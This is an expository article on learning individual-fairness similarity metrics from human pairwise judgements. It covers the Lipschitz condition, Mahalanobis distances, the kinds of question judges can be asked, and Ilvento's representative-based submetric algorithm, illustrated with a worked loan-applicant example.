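# Learning Individual-Fairness Similarity Metrics from Human Pairwise Judgements

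## Individual fairness and the similarity metric it needs

Individual fairness requires systems that make decisions about people to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand, such as lending, hiring, university admission or medical diagnosis. Applying this requirement takes a similarity metric for the task, a function that assigns a distance to each pair of people, where a small distance means that the system should treat them alike. Writing such a function by hand has proved hard, and since the late 2010s researchers have tried to learn it from people's comparisons of a few cases at a time.

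Aristotle stated the underlying principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) renders as "treat like cases as like". The same entry points out that the principle is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases equal, and *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a law paper on precedent, makes the same point about courts. Two loan applicants may have the same income, age and postcode but different repayment records, and the principle alone doesn't determine which of these features matter. A similarity metric specifies this numerically.

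The mathematical form of individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011, cited in later papers by its publication year, 2012). They were partly criticizing statistical parity, a group standard that requires the people who get a given outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the population. A firm can meet that standard and still wrong individuals, for example by choosing minority candidates it knows to be weak and then using their results as an excuse to discriminate later. Individual fairness instead compares pairs of people, so a strong minority candidate has a claim to the treatment that comparable candidates receive.

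### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision system as a randomised procedure. For each person $x$ it produces a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, written $M(x)$. The system is individually fair if, for every pair of people $x$ and $y$,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $d$ is the similarity metric and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of outcome probabilities are. This bound, called a Lipschitz condition, means that the difference between two people's outcome probabilities may not exceed the distance between the people under $d$.

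Randomized decisions allow treatment to change gradually as people become less alike. A system that could only approve or refuse with certainty would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart under the metric, because the distance between certain approval and certain refusal is 1.

One common choice for $D$ is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. With two outcomes, it is the absolute difference between the two approval probabilities. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) uses this form, $|h(x) - h(y)| \le d(x, y)$, where $h(x)$ is the probability of a positive decision for $x$.

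Suppose three people, A, B and C, apply for a loan, and a lender approves them with probabilities 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20.

| Pair | Distance | Gap in approval probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.05 | holds |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.50 | fails |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.45 | fails |

C differs from A and B, so the lender may treat C worse, but not this much worse. Raising C to 0.30 would repair both failures. Lowering A and B by 0.05 each and raising C by 0.05, which gives 0.65, 0.60 and 0.25, would also repair both. The second repair makes the largest single change as small as possible. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives a formula for that minimum, which here is half the worst excess, or 0.05.

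The condition leaves the choice between such repairs to the lender. Dwork and colleagues cast the problem as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation, in which the decision-maker minimises its own expected loss subject to one constraint per pair. Many systems satisfy these constraints. Approving everyone with probability 0.5 always does, and so does reversing the repaired scores to give A 0.35, B 0.40 and C 0.75. A distance does not show who deserves the better outcome. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the same metric can constrain both an advertiser who wants customers with good credit and one who wants customers with poor credit.

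Later papers vary the formula, which changes whose treatment counts as fair. *FairExpand* (2025) puts a constant $L$ in front of the distance, as many papers do. With $L = 1.3$, the lender's original probabilities would satisfy the condition for all three pairs, so the choice of constant is part of the fairness standard. The choice of $D$ also affects the result. Dwork and colleagues also consider using the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. A and B have similar approval probabilities, but their refusal probabilities are 0.30 and 0.35, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.15, which is above their distance of 0.10. A distance therefore has no meaning for fairness until someone specifies how much difference in treatment it permits.

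Shah presents a threshold version alongside the Lipschitz one. Under the threshold version, the scores of any two people within a cut-off distance may differ by at most a fixed tolerance, and the scores of people further apart are not directly constrained relative to each other. With a cut-off of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1, only the pair A and B would constrain the lender, and the original scores would pass. Shah notes that letting the permitted gap grow in proportion to distance is an extra modelling assumption. Someone who accepts a score gap of 0.1 between two similar people may not accept a gap of 0.2 between two people twice as far apart.

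### What kind of distance

In mathematics, a metric must satisfy a few rules. Distances are never negative, and the distance from any point to itself is zero. Symmetry requires $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$. The triangle inequality requires $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The distances between the three applicants satisfy this inequality, since A and C are 0.40 apart and the route through B is 0.45. The last rule is that two different points are never at distance zero.

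Fairness papers drop the rule that different people must be more than zero distance apart, which leaves a pseudometric. Two applicants who differ only in race are different people, but a lender should treat them identically. Setting the distance between them to zero expresses this requirement, because the Lipschitz condition then forces equal probabilities. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) notes that a hiring model that satisfies the condition under a metric that sets this distance to zero does not directly use race to discriminate. It may still do so indirectly. A metric that ignored race but gave great weight to postcode would do little against redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

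Dwork and colleagues do not strictly need the triangle inequality either. They require only that distances be non-negative, symmetric, and zero from each person to themselves. Even without the inequality, the fairness constraints combine along chains. If a judge placed A and C at 0.8 while keeping the other two distances, the gap in treatment between A and C still could not exceed 0.45, because the limits through B already cap it. Many learning methods do assume the inequality, but whether human similarity judgements obey it is an empirical question.

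The family of distances that recurs most often in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance. It describes each person by a list of numerical features and compares two lists $x$ and $x'$ by

$$d_M(x, x') = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top} M (x - x')},$$

where the matrix $M$ holds a weight for each feature and for each pair of features. $M$ must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that the quantity under the root is never negative. With two features the formula becomes

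$$d_M^2 = a\,\Delta_1^2 + b\,\Delta_2^2 + 2c\,\Delta_1\Delta_2,$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between the two people on each feature.

Suppose the first feature is income in tens of thousands of dollars and the second is years of clean repayment history, with weights $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.04$. If $c = 0$, an applicant who earns 30,000 dollars more than another and has two more clean years is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Setting $c = 0.01$ lets the features interact and raises the distance to about 0.61, because one applicant is stronger on both features. If the richer applicant instead has two fewer clean years, the distance with the same $c$ is about 0.36, because the two differences partly offset each other.

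Setting $a$ and $c$ to zero would remove income from the comparison, so people who differed only in income would be at distance zero. More generally, the matrix can ignore whole combinations of features. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) assume that the matrix has low rank, so only a few combinations of features count.

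The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced the distance in 1936, derived the matrix from the spread of the data. Fairness researchers treat it as unknown and fit it to judgements. This form is convenient, but it depends on features chosen beforehand. Shah stresses that the same matrix sets a different standard when applied to different coordinates. If the lender recorded income in thousands instead of tens of thousands and kept $a = 0.01$, income would count a hundred times as much in the squared distance. Unrecorded facts, such as the reason for a missed payment, cannot affect the distance.

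### Distances that are too large or too small

Any estimated metric will be wrong for some pairs, and the harm depends on the direction of the error. An estimate that is too large permits unfair treatment. Suppose the true distance between A and B is 0.10 but the estimate is 0.50. The lender may then approve A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.20, and an auditor who checks the decisions against the estimated metric will find nothing wrong.

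Now suppose that the estimated distance between A and C is 0.05 when the true distance is 0.40. The lender must approve the two at nearly the same rate, even though the true distance would permit a larger difference. If C is much less likely to repay, the lender will refuse more good borrowers, accept more bad ones, or both. In the linear program, reducing a distance tightens a constraint, so the minimum loss can rise but never fall.

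Only the first error breaks the definition. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) therefore looks for a submetric, an approximation that never exceeds the true distance by more than a small stated error. A metric that put everyone at distance zero would meet this condition but force the same probability on every applicant, so she also asks that a good share of pairs keep a good share of their true distance. Dwork and colleagues had earlier proposed judging an approximation by its distortion, the largest factor by which it departs from the true metric in either direction. By that measure, estimates of 0.05 and 0.20 for A and B are equally bad, although only the estimate of 0.20 lets the lender double the permitted gap.

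Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly but not treating different people differently, and a fuller idea of justice may require both. Aristotle also held that people who are unequal in relevant respects are due unequal shares. Ilvento concedes that treating different people differently may matter just as much in some cases, such as tax rates. A metric that put a poor household and a rich one close together would satisfy her safety requirement but rule out a progressive tax.

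A faulty metric can make some distances too large and others too small. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) reports a simulation with two features, in which the correct metric ignores the first feature and counts only the second. The researchers then rotated the ignored direction so that it mixed the two features. Their statistical test for unfairness still showed that a fair model puts no weight on the first feature, but it began to reject models that relied heavily on the second, even though that reliance was legitimate. Shrinking every distance by a common factor would not correct this error, because the metric would still weight the wrong features.

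### Why the metric's source stayed open

Similarity depends on the task, so each new kind of decision needs its own metric. Olson and colleagues give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the distance between two images should reflect only the features related to pneumonia. The same two patients might be very different as candidates for a knee operation but indistinguishable as mortgage applicants.

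Dwork and colleagues left open where these metrics would come from. Their method works with any metric, right or wrong, and they described the availability of a suitable one as one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally the metric would capture who is truly similar to whom. Otherwise it would be society's best current approximation, public and open to revision. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it. This fits their distrust of decision-makers, since a lender that wrote its own metric could place any two applicants far enough apart to justify treating them as differently as it wished.

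Dwork and colleagues did suggest existing measures as a starting point. Credit scores already compare borrowers, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. But such measures can reflect past disadvantage. One rationale for affirmative action, as Dwork and colleagues describe it, is the belief that the metric misses potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group belong closer to the strongest members of the majority than their records suggest. Whether a given distance is too large is then a moral dispute that more data on repayment or grades will not settle. Dwork and colleagues thought that comparisons across groups might require human insight. They also asked how many pairs an expert panel would have to judge if it could supply the true distance for any pair, a research problem that others later took up.

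*Individual Fairness Revisited* starts from an existing model rather than a metric. It finds a tightest metric under which the model counts as fair, so that people can inspect that metric. For a model that adds up weighted features, the metric uses the size of each weight. Nobody has to specify distances in advance, but a person still has to decide whether the resulting distances suit the task.

Human comparisons could help specify a similarity metric because people may find it easier to recognise similar cases than to state a rule for similarity. Ilvento treats fairness as something that "one can identify but not necessarily describe". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts that Gillen and colleagues (2018) had already considered a regulator who "knows unfairness when they see it" and need not define similarity. Ilvento imagines a judge comparing college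 applications. The judge cannot compare two complete files line by line in her head, and probably reduces each to a rough sense of talent and work ethic. She may be unable to explain how she does this, but her answers about which applicants are alike would still reflect it. This is a conjecture about how people judge. It also assumes a fair-minded judge who knows the field, without settling who that should be.

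Fourteen years after the definition appeared, Olson and colleagues still name the lack of a similarity metric as the main obstacle to wide use of individual fairness. They argue that expert judgement could in theory serve as a good proxy, but that experts can rarely assess a whole population. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, so a workable method has to collect judgements on a small fraction of them and infer the remaining distances, including those for people who have not yet applied.

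## The questions judges can be asked and what the answers reveal

Researchers have proposed at least eight kinds of question for learning what people think about similarity. To compare them, we add a fourth loan applicant, D, to the three from the previous section. The lender approves A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.70, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.45. We assume that a judge's views exactly match the distances below.

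| Pair | Distance | Gap in approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The judge also thinks A and B are the strongest applicants and C is the weakest. She would treat two people alike if they are less than about 0.18 apart. She would answer as follows.

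| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat alike | Should the lender treat A and B alike? | Yes |
| Ordered pair | Should A and C get the same treatment, A at least as good as C, C at least as good as A, or is there no constraint? | A at least as good as C |
| Triplet | Is A more similar to B or to C? | B |
| Quad | Are A and B further apart than C and D? | No |
| Distance | How far apart are A and C, from 0 to 1? | 0.40 |
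| Acceptable gap | A and B are similar. Is a gap of 0.05 between their scores acceptable? | Yes |
| Absolute rating | How likely is each applicant to repay, from 1 to 5? | A 5, B 5, D 3, C 2 |
| Unfairness report | Which of the lender's decisions are unfair? | C's, compared with A's, B's and D's |

### Equal treatment and ordered treatment

Shah used the treat-alike question in a study of criminal defendants: "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" Our judge would say yes for A and B and for C and D, and no for the other four pairs. These answers place her cut-off between 0.15 and 0.20, but they don't show how different she thinks the people in each pair are. A and B get the same yes as C and D, and a pair 0.20 apart gets the same no as a pair 0.40 apart. The answers also don't show how closely the scores of two similar people must match. Shah's instructions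 called two defendants similar if "significantly different" risk scores would be unfair, so each judge had to decide what counts as significant.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) describe the four-option question in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. If $h(x)$ is the probability that $x$ gets the good outcome, the answer "A at least as good as C" requires $h(A) \ge h(C)$, "the same" requires $h(A) = h(C)$, and "no constraint" requires nothing. The question therefore captures direction, which a symmetric distance cannot. The reversed scores in the previous section, 0.35 for A and 0.75 for C, respected every distance but would violate the first answer. However, that answer puts no limit on A's advantage, so the lender could always approve A and always refuse C.

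Jung and colleagues deliberately avoid asking whether A should get the loan. They treat fairness as a matter of equal outcomes and leave correct outcomes to the learning algorithm. They illustrate the difference with a story about Sidney Morgenbesser. After the Columbia University protests of the 1960s, he reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly. They had hit him without provocation, but they did the same to everyone else. Similarly, a lender that refused all four applicants would satisfy any set of answers to the ordered question.

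The judge's answers need not be transitive. She may say that A and B should be treated equally, and that B and D should be too, yet choose "no constraint" for A and D. The lender must still treat A and D equally to satisfy her first two answers.

### Comparisons of distance have no unit

Ilvento defines the triplet question as a test of whether $d(a, b) < d(a, c)$, with ties counted in favour of $c$. The quad question tests whether $d(a, b) > d(x, y)$ for two separate pairs. She considers it slightly more work than the triplet question because the judge must read one more file.

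Triplet questions compare only distances that share a person. The four applicants allow twelve such questions, and the answers settle all but two of the fifteen possible comparisons among the six distances. The two unsettled comparisons are whether A and B are closer than C and D, and whether A and D are closer than B and C. If A and B were 0.16 apart instead of 0.10, all twelve answers would stay the same, but the answer to the quad question in the table would change.

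Even a complete set of error-free triplets and quads determines only the order of the distances. Doubling every distance leaves every answer unchanged, because $d(a, b) < d(a, c)$ holds exactly when $2d(a, b) < 2d(a, c)$. But the Lipschitz condition compares each distance with a gap in approval probability, which does not double. Under the judge's distances, the lender treats C unfairly relative to each of the other three. Under doubled distances all six pairs pass, and under halved distances every pair except A and B fails. More triplets and quads would not show which of these standards the judge holds.

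Replacing every distance with its square root also goes undetected, because the result is a valid metric that keeps the distances in the same order. If C is four times as far from A as B is under the original metric, it is only twice as far under the new one. Assuming a Mahalanobis distance limits such distortions, but multiplying the whole matrix by four still doubles every distance without changing any answer.

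### Where the unit can come from

Asking a judge for a numerical distance supplies the unit directly. If a researcher knows every distance up to a common multiplier, one answer, such as "A and B are 0.10 apart", determines them all. If the researcher knows only their order, a few such answers give bounds on the other distances. B is closest to A, followed by D and then C, so if a judge puts B at 0.10 from A and C at 0.40, D's distance from A lies between those values.

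Ilvento expects these answers to be hard to give. Few people are used to producing consistent numerical distances, and keeping new numbers consistent with old ones may get harder as the questions accumulate. The judge also has to understand how the system will use the number. Under the Lipschitz condition, a distance of 0.10 lets two people's approval probabilities differ by up to ten percentage points, a gap that a judge who only meant "rather similar" has not endorsed.

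Shah instead combines treat-alike answers with a tolerance. Shah scales the fitted distance so that the boundary between similar and dissimilar pairs is at 1. In a separate question, respondents see the profiles of two similar people, their risk scores and the difference between the scores, and mark the difference as acceptable or not. If our judge accepts a gap of 0.05 and rejects one of 0.15, her tolerance lies between them. With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender's scores for A and B pass and those for C and D fail. Doubling every distance and moving the boundary to match would change neither result.

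Both questions are necessary because, in Shah's model, answers about similarity give no information about tolerance. For the acceptable-gap question, Shah told respondents that an earlier phase had already confirmed the two defendants as similar. Respondents who disagreed could still only choose "acceptable" or "not acceptable", so an answer of "acceptable" may reflect doubt about the similarity rather than a high tolerance. Jung and colleagues add a tolerance to the constraints instead of asking judges for one, and study how results change as they vary it.

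Reports of unfair decisions also give information about scale, because they concern actual scores. Jung and colleagues cite the example of James Blake, who tweeted after an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final that he had said worse without being penalised. If our judge reports that the lender treated C unfairly compared with A, the distance between A and C must be below their score gap of 0.50. If she has examined A and D and has no complaint, their distance must be at least their score gap of 0.25. Doubling the distances would remove all three of her complaints, so these reports can distinguish standards that triplets cannot.

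Each report gives only a one-sided limit. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) assumes that such reports reflect a Mahalanobis distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) makes no assumption about the metric's form. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), an institution periodically hires panels of auditors, such as financial experts and ethicists, who report unfair assessments but need not state the size of a violation. The evidence depends on the decisions the system makes. If the lender gave A and C the same score, the audit would not show how large a gap between them was permissible. A missing report is also ambiguous, since an auditor may have accepted the pair or never compared it. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, instead imagine an expert who accepts or rejects a whole classifier.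 From these verdicts they recover only a coarse metric in which every distance is 0 or 1.

Judges' errors can supply a unit too, if a researcher assumes a formula for them. Olson and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model, a model of noisy comparison in which answers become more certain as the gap between the options grows. The probability that a judge correctly says that A is closer to B than to C is

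$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d(A,C)^2 - d(A,B)^2)}}.$$

The share of correct answers is about 0.54 with the distances above and about 0.65 with doubled distances, so repeating the questions reveals the scale. But this scale reflects how consistently a judge answers, not how differently the lender may treat people. If two judges hold the same opinions but one is careful and the other hurried, the careful judge makes fewer errors. The model therefore assigns her larger distances, and her metric allows the lender to treat people more unequally.

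Ilvento's model of an imprecise judge has a similar feature. The judge may answer that a comparison is "too close to call", and always does so when the two distances differ by less than a fixed amount. Doubling all distances would make some of these answers definite, so the answers help to fix the scale, but only if the researcher knows that amount in units of distance.

### Three meanings of "similar"

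A judge asked about similarity may be asked whether two people resemble each other, whether they pose the same risk or have the same merit, or whether they should get the same treatment. Suppose two university applicants have the same grades and admissions test score, but one had two years of private coaching and the other prepared alone. They are almost identical on paper, but a judge may think the uncoached applicant has more ability, since she reached the same score with less help. The judge may then say that the university should treat the two alike because it promised to select on scores, or that it should treat the uncoached applicant at least as well as the coached one.

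If the uncoached applicant had scored slightly lower, the two files would resemble each other less, but the judge might consider the applicants equal in merit and want them treated equally. A researcher who asked only "How similar are these applicants?" would not know whether the answer described the files' resemblance or the applicants' merit and deserved treatment. Olson and colleagues suggest a triplet question for chest X-rays that avoids some of this confusion, in which judges choose the image that is more similar "in terms of the evidence for pneumonia". Shah's question is directly about treatment, which is what individual fairness regulates.

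Absolute ratings usually concern risk or merit. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked people how likely defendants were to reoffend and derived similarity comparisons from the ratings. In our loan example, the judge rated D 3, C 2 and A 5, so D would count as more similar to C than to A. This conversion puts everyone on a single line, with equally rated people at the same point. A recent graduate with no credit history and an older borrower with several missed payments might both get a 3, although a judge might not want the lender to treat them alike.

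Using such ratings for fairness assumes that equal risk calls for equal treatment, which people may reject in criminal justice. In the Florida records that Jung and colleagues used, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood can raise the measured rate. A judge could correctly predict that one defendant is more likely to be arrested again and still want both treated alike. Judges who believe the police target minorities can discount those defendants' criminal records when asked about equal treatment, as Jung and colleagues point out, but not when asked to predict arrests.

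### Whether comparing is easier than rating

Ilvento expected triplets to be much easier for judges than numerical distances, partly because researchers in image processing and computer vision had used them successfully. Olson and colleagues cite her for the same claim. Wang and colleagues cite a psychology paper, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* by Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), which reviews experiments in which people hear a tone or see a line and must name its position in a known set. People do surprisingly badly at this, even when they can easily tell neighbouring items apart. In one experiment, they could distinguish two neighbouring items almost perfectly when those were the only two, but did much worse on the same items within a larger set. In another, widening the range of tones from 420–563 hertz to 363–652 hertz barely helped.

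Answers in these experiments also drifted towards the preceding item. Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no stable internal scale and judge each item by its difference from the last one. If the same happens with loan applicants, an applicant's rating will depend partly on who came before. Wang and colleagues presented defendants in random order to reduce such effects.

This evidence supports the claim about triplets only indirectly. Tones and lines vary along one dimension and have a correct label, whereas applicants differ in many ways and have no correct distance between them. Telling two tones apart is also more like asking whether A or B is the better risk than like answering a triplet, which involves the harder task of weighing one difference against another. Order affects comparisons too, since Stewart and colleagues note the same drift in judgements of relative intensity.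 Psychologists also dispute the explanation, and *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against it, although this dispute is about why people identify single items badly.

Education researchers have had a similar argument about marking students' work by comparing one piece with another. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) argues that the literature treats the psychological case for the method superficially. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), Jones and Inglis responded by summarising a decade of findings on validity and reliability. Such findings can support using comparisons in marking without showing that comparing is generally easier than rating.

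Direct tests of the two formats are more useful here. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* compared online workers' numerical ratings of pairs of faces with their rankings of triplets. Ratings offer more precision, but the triplets were significantly better for learning about individual subjects. This is the closest of these tests to the fairness task, though judging whether faces look alike doesn't require deciding what anyone is owed.

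Ratings can be sorted into comparisons, but this shows that ratings contain more information only if both kinds of answer contain the same kind of error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes this point and reports experiments showing that the errors differ. Comparisons derived from ratings are therefore no substitute for comparisons that people make directly. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), the average error per answer was often significantly higher for scores. Comparisons gave better estimates when their error was low enough to make up for the coarser answers, so neither format is always better.

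Wang and colleagues argue that ratings are practical because they often exist already. Recommendation systems record which films people click on, not which of two films they prefer, and a bank may hold years of loan officers' assessments. Ratings also require fewer judgements, since rating 200 people once gives an answer, or a tie, for each of about 3.9 million possible triplets. But old assessments reflect what officers thought about risk at the time, including any prejudice. If the aim is to correct past decisions, a smaller set of new answers about equal treatment may be more useful.

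### What the profile shows the judge

An answer also depends on what the judge is shown. Jung and colleagues showed participants each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and the severity of the charge. One sample pair consisted of a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old African-American man with ten, both charged with felonies. The researchers hid whether each defendant had later reoffended because they wanted views about fair predictions. They also gave no guidance on what fairness meant.

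Shah left race off the profile cards, but each task included only African-American or only Caucasian defendants, and its heading named the group. Judges therefore knew every defendant's race and never compared defendants across the two groups, so their answers could not show how an African-American defendant should be treated relative to a Caucasian one with a similar record.

Judges who are shown a person's race or sex may let prejudice affect their answers, but without that information they can't allow for unequal policing or unequal opportunity. Ilvento doubts that designers can remove every clue to such traits, and thinks that judges sometimes need the information to assess fairness. She suggests asking judges whether a sensitive trait should affect a comparison. If a judge says no, other judges could answer the same question with the trait removed or altered, and a different result would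 call for further review. She does not regard this as a complete remedy. It would also miss a bias that all the judges share about another detail, such as a postcode.

The profile should also match the features that the metric can use. Shah's cards described the charge, but the fitted distance used only its degree, felony or misdemeanour. If a judge found two felonies very different because of their descriptions, the distance could not represent that reason. Layout also matters, because comparing many people with the same reference person may anchor judges' answers to that person, as Ilvento warns.

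Some profiles leave out a fact that would decide the question. Ilvento imagines a college applicant who spent a year away from school. The file may not show whether the applicant was ill or suspended, and the two call for different judgements. She proposes letting judges request more information and recording it for later judges, though she expects this to be expensive.

People also differ in what they report about themselves. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) cites a LinkedIn finding that women in the United States list 11% fewer skills than men with similar occupations and experience. Rewriting every profile in the same tone cannot restore a skill that someone never mentioned, so Du and colleagues built a system that asks job-seekers follow-up questions. It chooses from a fixed list written by people, picking the questions most likely to settle whether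 the person has a given skill. The system was trained on simulated people generated by a language model, and its value for real applicants has yet to be shown. It also estimates merit, but does not determine how employers should treat two equally skilled people.

Giving judges extra information also causes a problem when a system has to judge new applicants. If judges learn why one student left school but the system records only the missing year, two students with identical records may need different treatment. Ilvento argues that people may need to keep overseeing decisions where judges agree but a system cannot reproduce their judgements.

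## Approximating one judge's metric from comparisons

Triplets leave a metric without a unit. Numerical distances supply one, but judges find them hard to give. In 2019 Ilvento proposed asking a judge many triplet questions and only a few distance questions, and published the work in 2020. The work is theoretical, involved no human judges, and assumes no particular form for the metric, such as Mahalanobis. The basic version assumes a single judge who answers every question without error, never changes her mind, and gives numerical distances that agree with her triplets.

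### Estimates that err on the low side

Because only overestimated distances endanger fairness, Ilvento aims for a submetric. In her formal definition, an estimate $d'$ is an $\alpha$-submetric of the judge's true metric $d$ if, for every pair of people $u$ and $v$,

$$d'(u, v) \le d(u, v) + \alpha.$$

A lender that respects $d'$ then exceeds the judge's limits by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, two people whom the judge places 0.10 apart might get approval probabilities 0.15 apart. The error matters most for people who are nearly alike, since 0.05 is half of 0.10 but only an eighth of 0.40. Subtracting $\alpha$ from every estimate and replacing negative results with zero removes the excess, but it also sets the distance between some slightly different people to zero.

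Ilvento's second requirement, nontriviality, limits how much distances may shrink. A submetric is $(\beta, c)$-nontrivial if a random pair from the population keeps at least a fraction $c$ of its true distance with probability at least $\beta$. For example, a (0.8, 0.5)-nontrivial submetric preserves at least half the true distance for at least 80% of pairs, while the distances between the remaining pairs may shrink to zero.

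### Distances from a representative

To build a submetric, Ilvento picks one reference person, the representative $r$, and compares how far the others are from that person. The estimated distance between $x$ and $y$ is

$$d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) - d(r, y)|.$$

The approximation $d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) - d(r, y)|$ never exceeds the true distance $d(x, y)$. By the triangle inequality, $d(r, x) \le d(r, y) + d(x, y)$, so $d(r, x) - d(r, y) \le d(x, y)$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the same bound on $d(r, y) - d(r, x)$. The absolute value equals one of these two differences, so $d_r(x, y) \le d(x, y)$.

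With applicant A as the representative, B is at distance 0.10 and C at 0.40, so the estimated distance between B and C is 0.30. The true distance is 0.35. The estimate therefore reduces the difference the lender is permitted between B and C by five percentage points, without reducing anyone's protection.

The proof assumes the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness does not require. If the judge put A and C at 0.80 and kept the other two distances, the estimate for B and C would be 0.70, twice the distance she gave. The lender could then treat B and C far more unequally than she allows. Ilvento's safety guarantee therefore holds only for a judge whose distances obey the inequality.

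### Sorting first, measuring afterwards

Asking for every person's distance from the representative would take $N$ distance questions for $N$ people. To avoid most of these, Ilvento's algorithm starts with triplet questions of the form "Is A more similar to B or to C?", where A is always the representative. The answers let a researcher sort everyone by distance from A before asking for any distances. The researcher compares each new person with the person in the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the half where the new person belongs, and so on until only one place is left. Sorting 16 people this way takes at most 49 triplets.

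The judge's numerical answers then label the sorted list:

1. Ask how far the first and last people in the list are from the representative.
2. If the two distances differ by no more than $\alpha$, give everyone in the list the first person's distance.
3. Otherwise, cut the list in half and repeat these steps for each half, reusing earlier answers.

Suppose 16 people need labels and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Eight are between 0.10 and 0.18 from the representative, and the other eight are between 0.40 and 0.48. The judge puts the nearest person at 0.10 and the furthest at 0.48. These distances differ by 0.38, which is more than $\alpha$, so the researcher splits the list into two groups of eight. The judge then puts the last person in the near group at 0.18 and the first person in the far group at 0.40. Each group spans 0.08, which is less than $\alpha$, so the researcher labels everyone in the near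 group 0.10 and everyone in the far group 0.40, having asked four distance questions instead of 16.

The resulting submetric puts people from different groups 0.30 apart. The true distance between someone at 0.18 and someone at 0.40 could be as low as 0.22, so the estimate may be 0.08 too large, which is within the permitted error. This happens because rounding reduced one person's distance by 0.08 and left the other's unchanged. Subtracting $\alpha$ lowers the estimate to 0.20, which doesn't exceed the true distance. Within each group the estimate is zero, so the lender must treat all eight people identically, however different the judge thinks they are.

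For $N$ people, Ilvento's bounds are $O(N \log N)$ triplets and $O(\max(1/\alpha, \log N))$ distance questions, where $O$ means the count grows no faster than the expression, up to a constant factor. The triplet bound matches the number of comparisons that sorting usually takes. For 1,000 people, that is at most 8,977 triplets.

The bound on distance questions has two terms because a list can take many questions to label if its distances are spread out, or if it is long and contains an outlier. If the distances run evenly from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the researcher has to cut the list into 16 pieces before each is narrow enough. That takes 32 questions, whether the list holds 1,024 people or a million. If everyone's distance is 0.10 except one person's, which is 0.90, each cut leaves one half that needs no more cuts and another that contains the outlier. Isolating the outlier takes 20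 questions for 1,024 people and 40 for about a million.

When both problems occur together, the bound holds only if $\alpha$ stays fixed, as Ilvento's proof assumes. Suppose 1,024 people form eight blocks of 128, and the distance jumps by 0.12 just before the last person in each block. The researcher must find each jump separately, which takes 112 questions, still far fewer than 1,024. If $\alpha$ can also shrink, the worst case grows roughly like $\log N$ times $1/\alpha$, which is more than the larger of the two. Ilvento notes that the bad cases are unlikely when distances are spread smoothly.

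Olson and colleagues object that the method requires perfect triplet answers, as well as numerical distances that may be hard to obtain. A single wrong triplet could place someone from the near group in the middle of the far group. That person would get a distance of 0.40, and the judge might never get another question about them. Ilvento also gives a relaxed version for imprecise judges, with larger errors in the result.

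### What one representative misses

If two people are equally far from the representative, their estimated distance is zero, but their true distance could be anything from zero to twice either person's distance from the representative. The choice of representative therefore matters a great deal, as the example of the four loan applicants shows.

| Pair | True distance | Estimate from A | Estimate from C | Estimate from D |
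|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

D lies between A and C in the judge's view. The strongest and weakest applicants therefore look almost alike when measured from D, and the lender would have to approve them at rates within 0.10 of each other. A and C are at the two extremes, so measuring from either gives much better estimates.

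Ilvento's remedy is to use several representatives and keep the largest estimate for each pair. The largest estimate never exceeds the true distance because none of the estimates do. A sum of the estimates could exceed it, and an average can underestimate it more than the largest estimate does, with no benefit. With A and C as representatives, the larger estimate equals the true distance for all six pairs.

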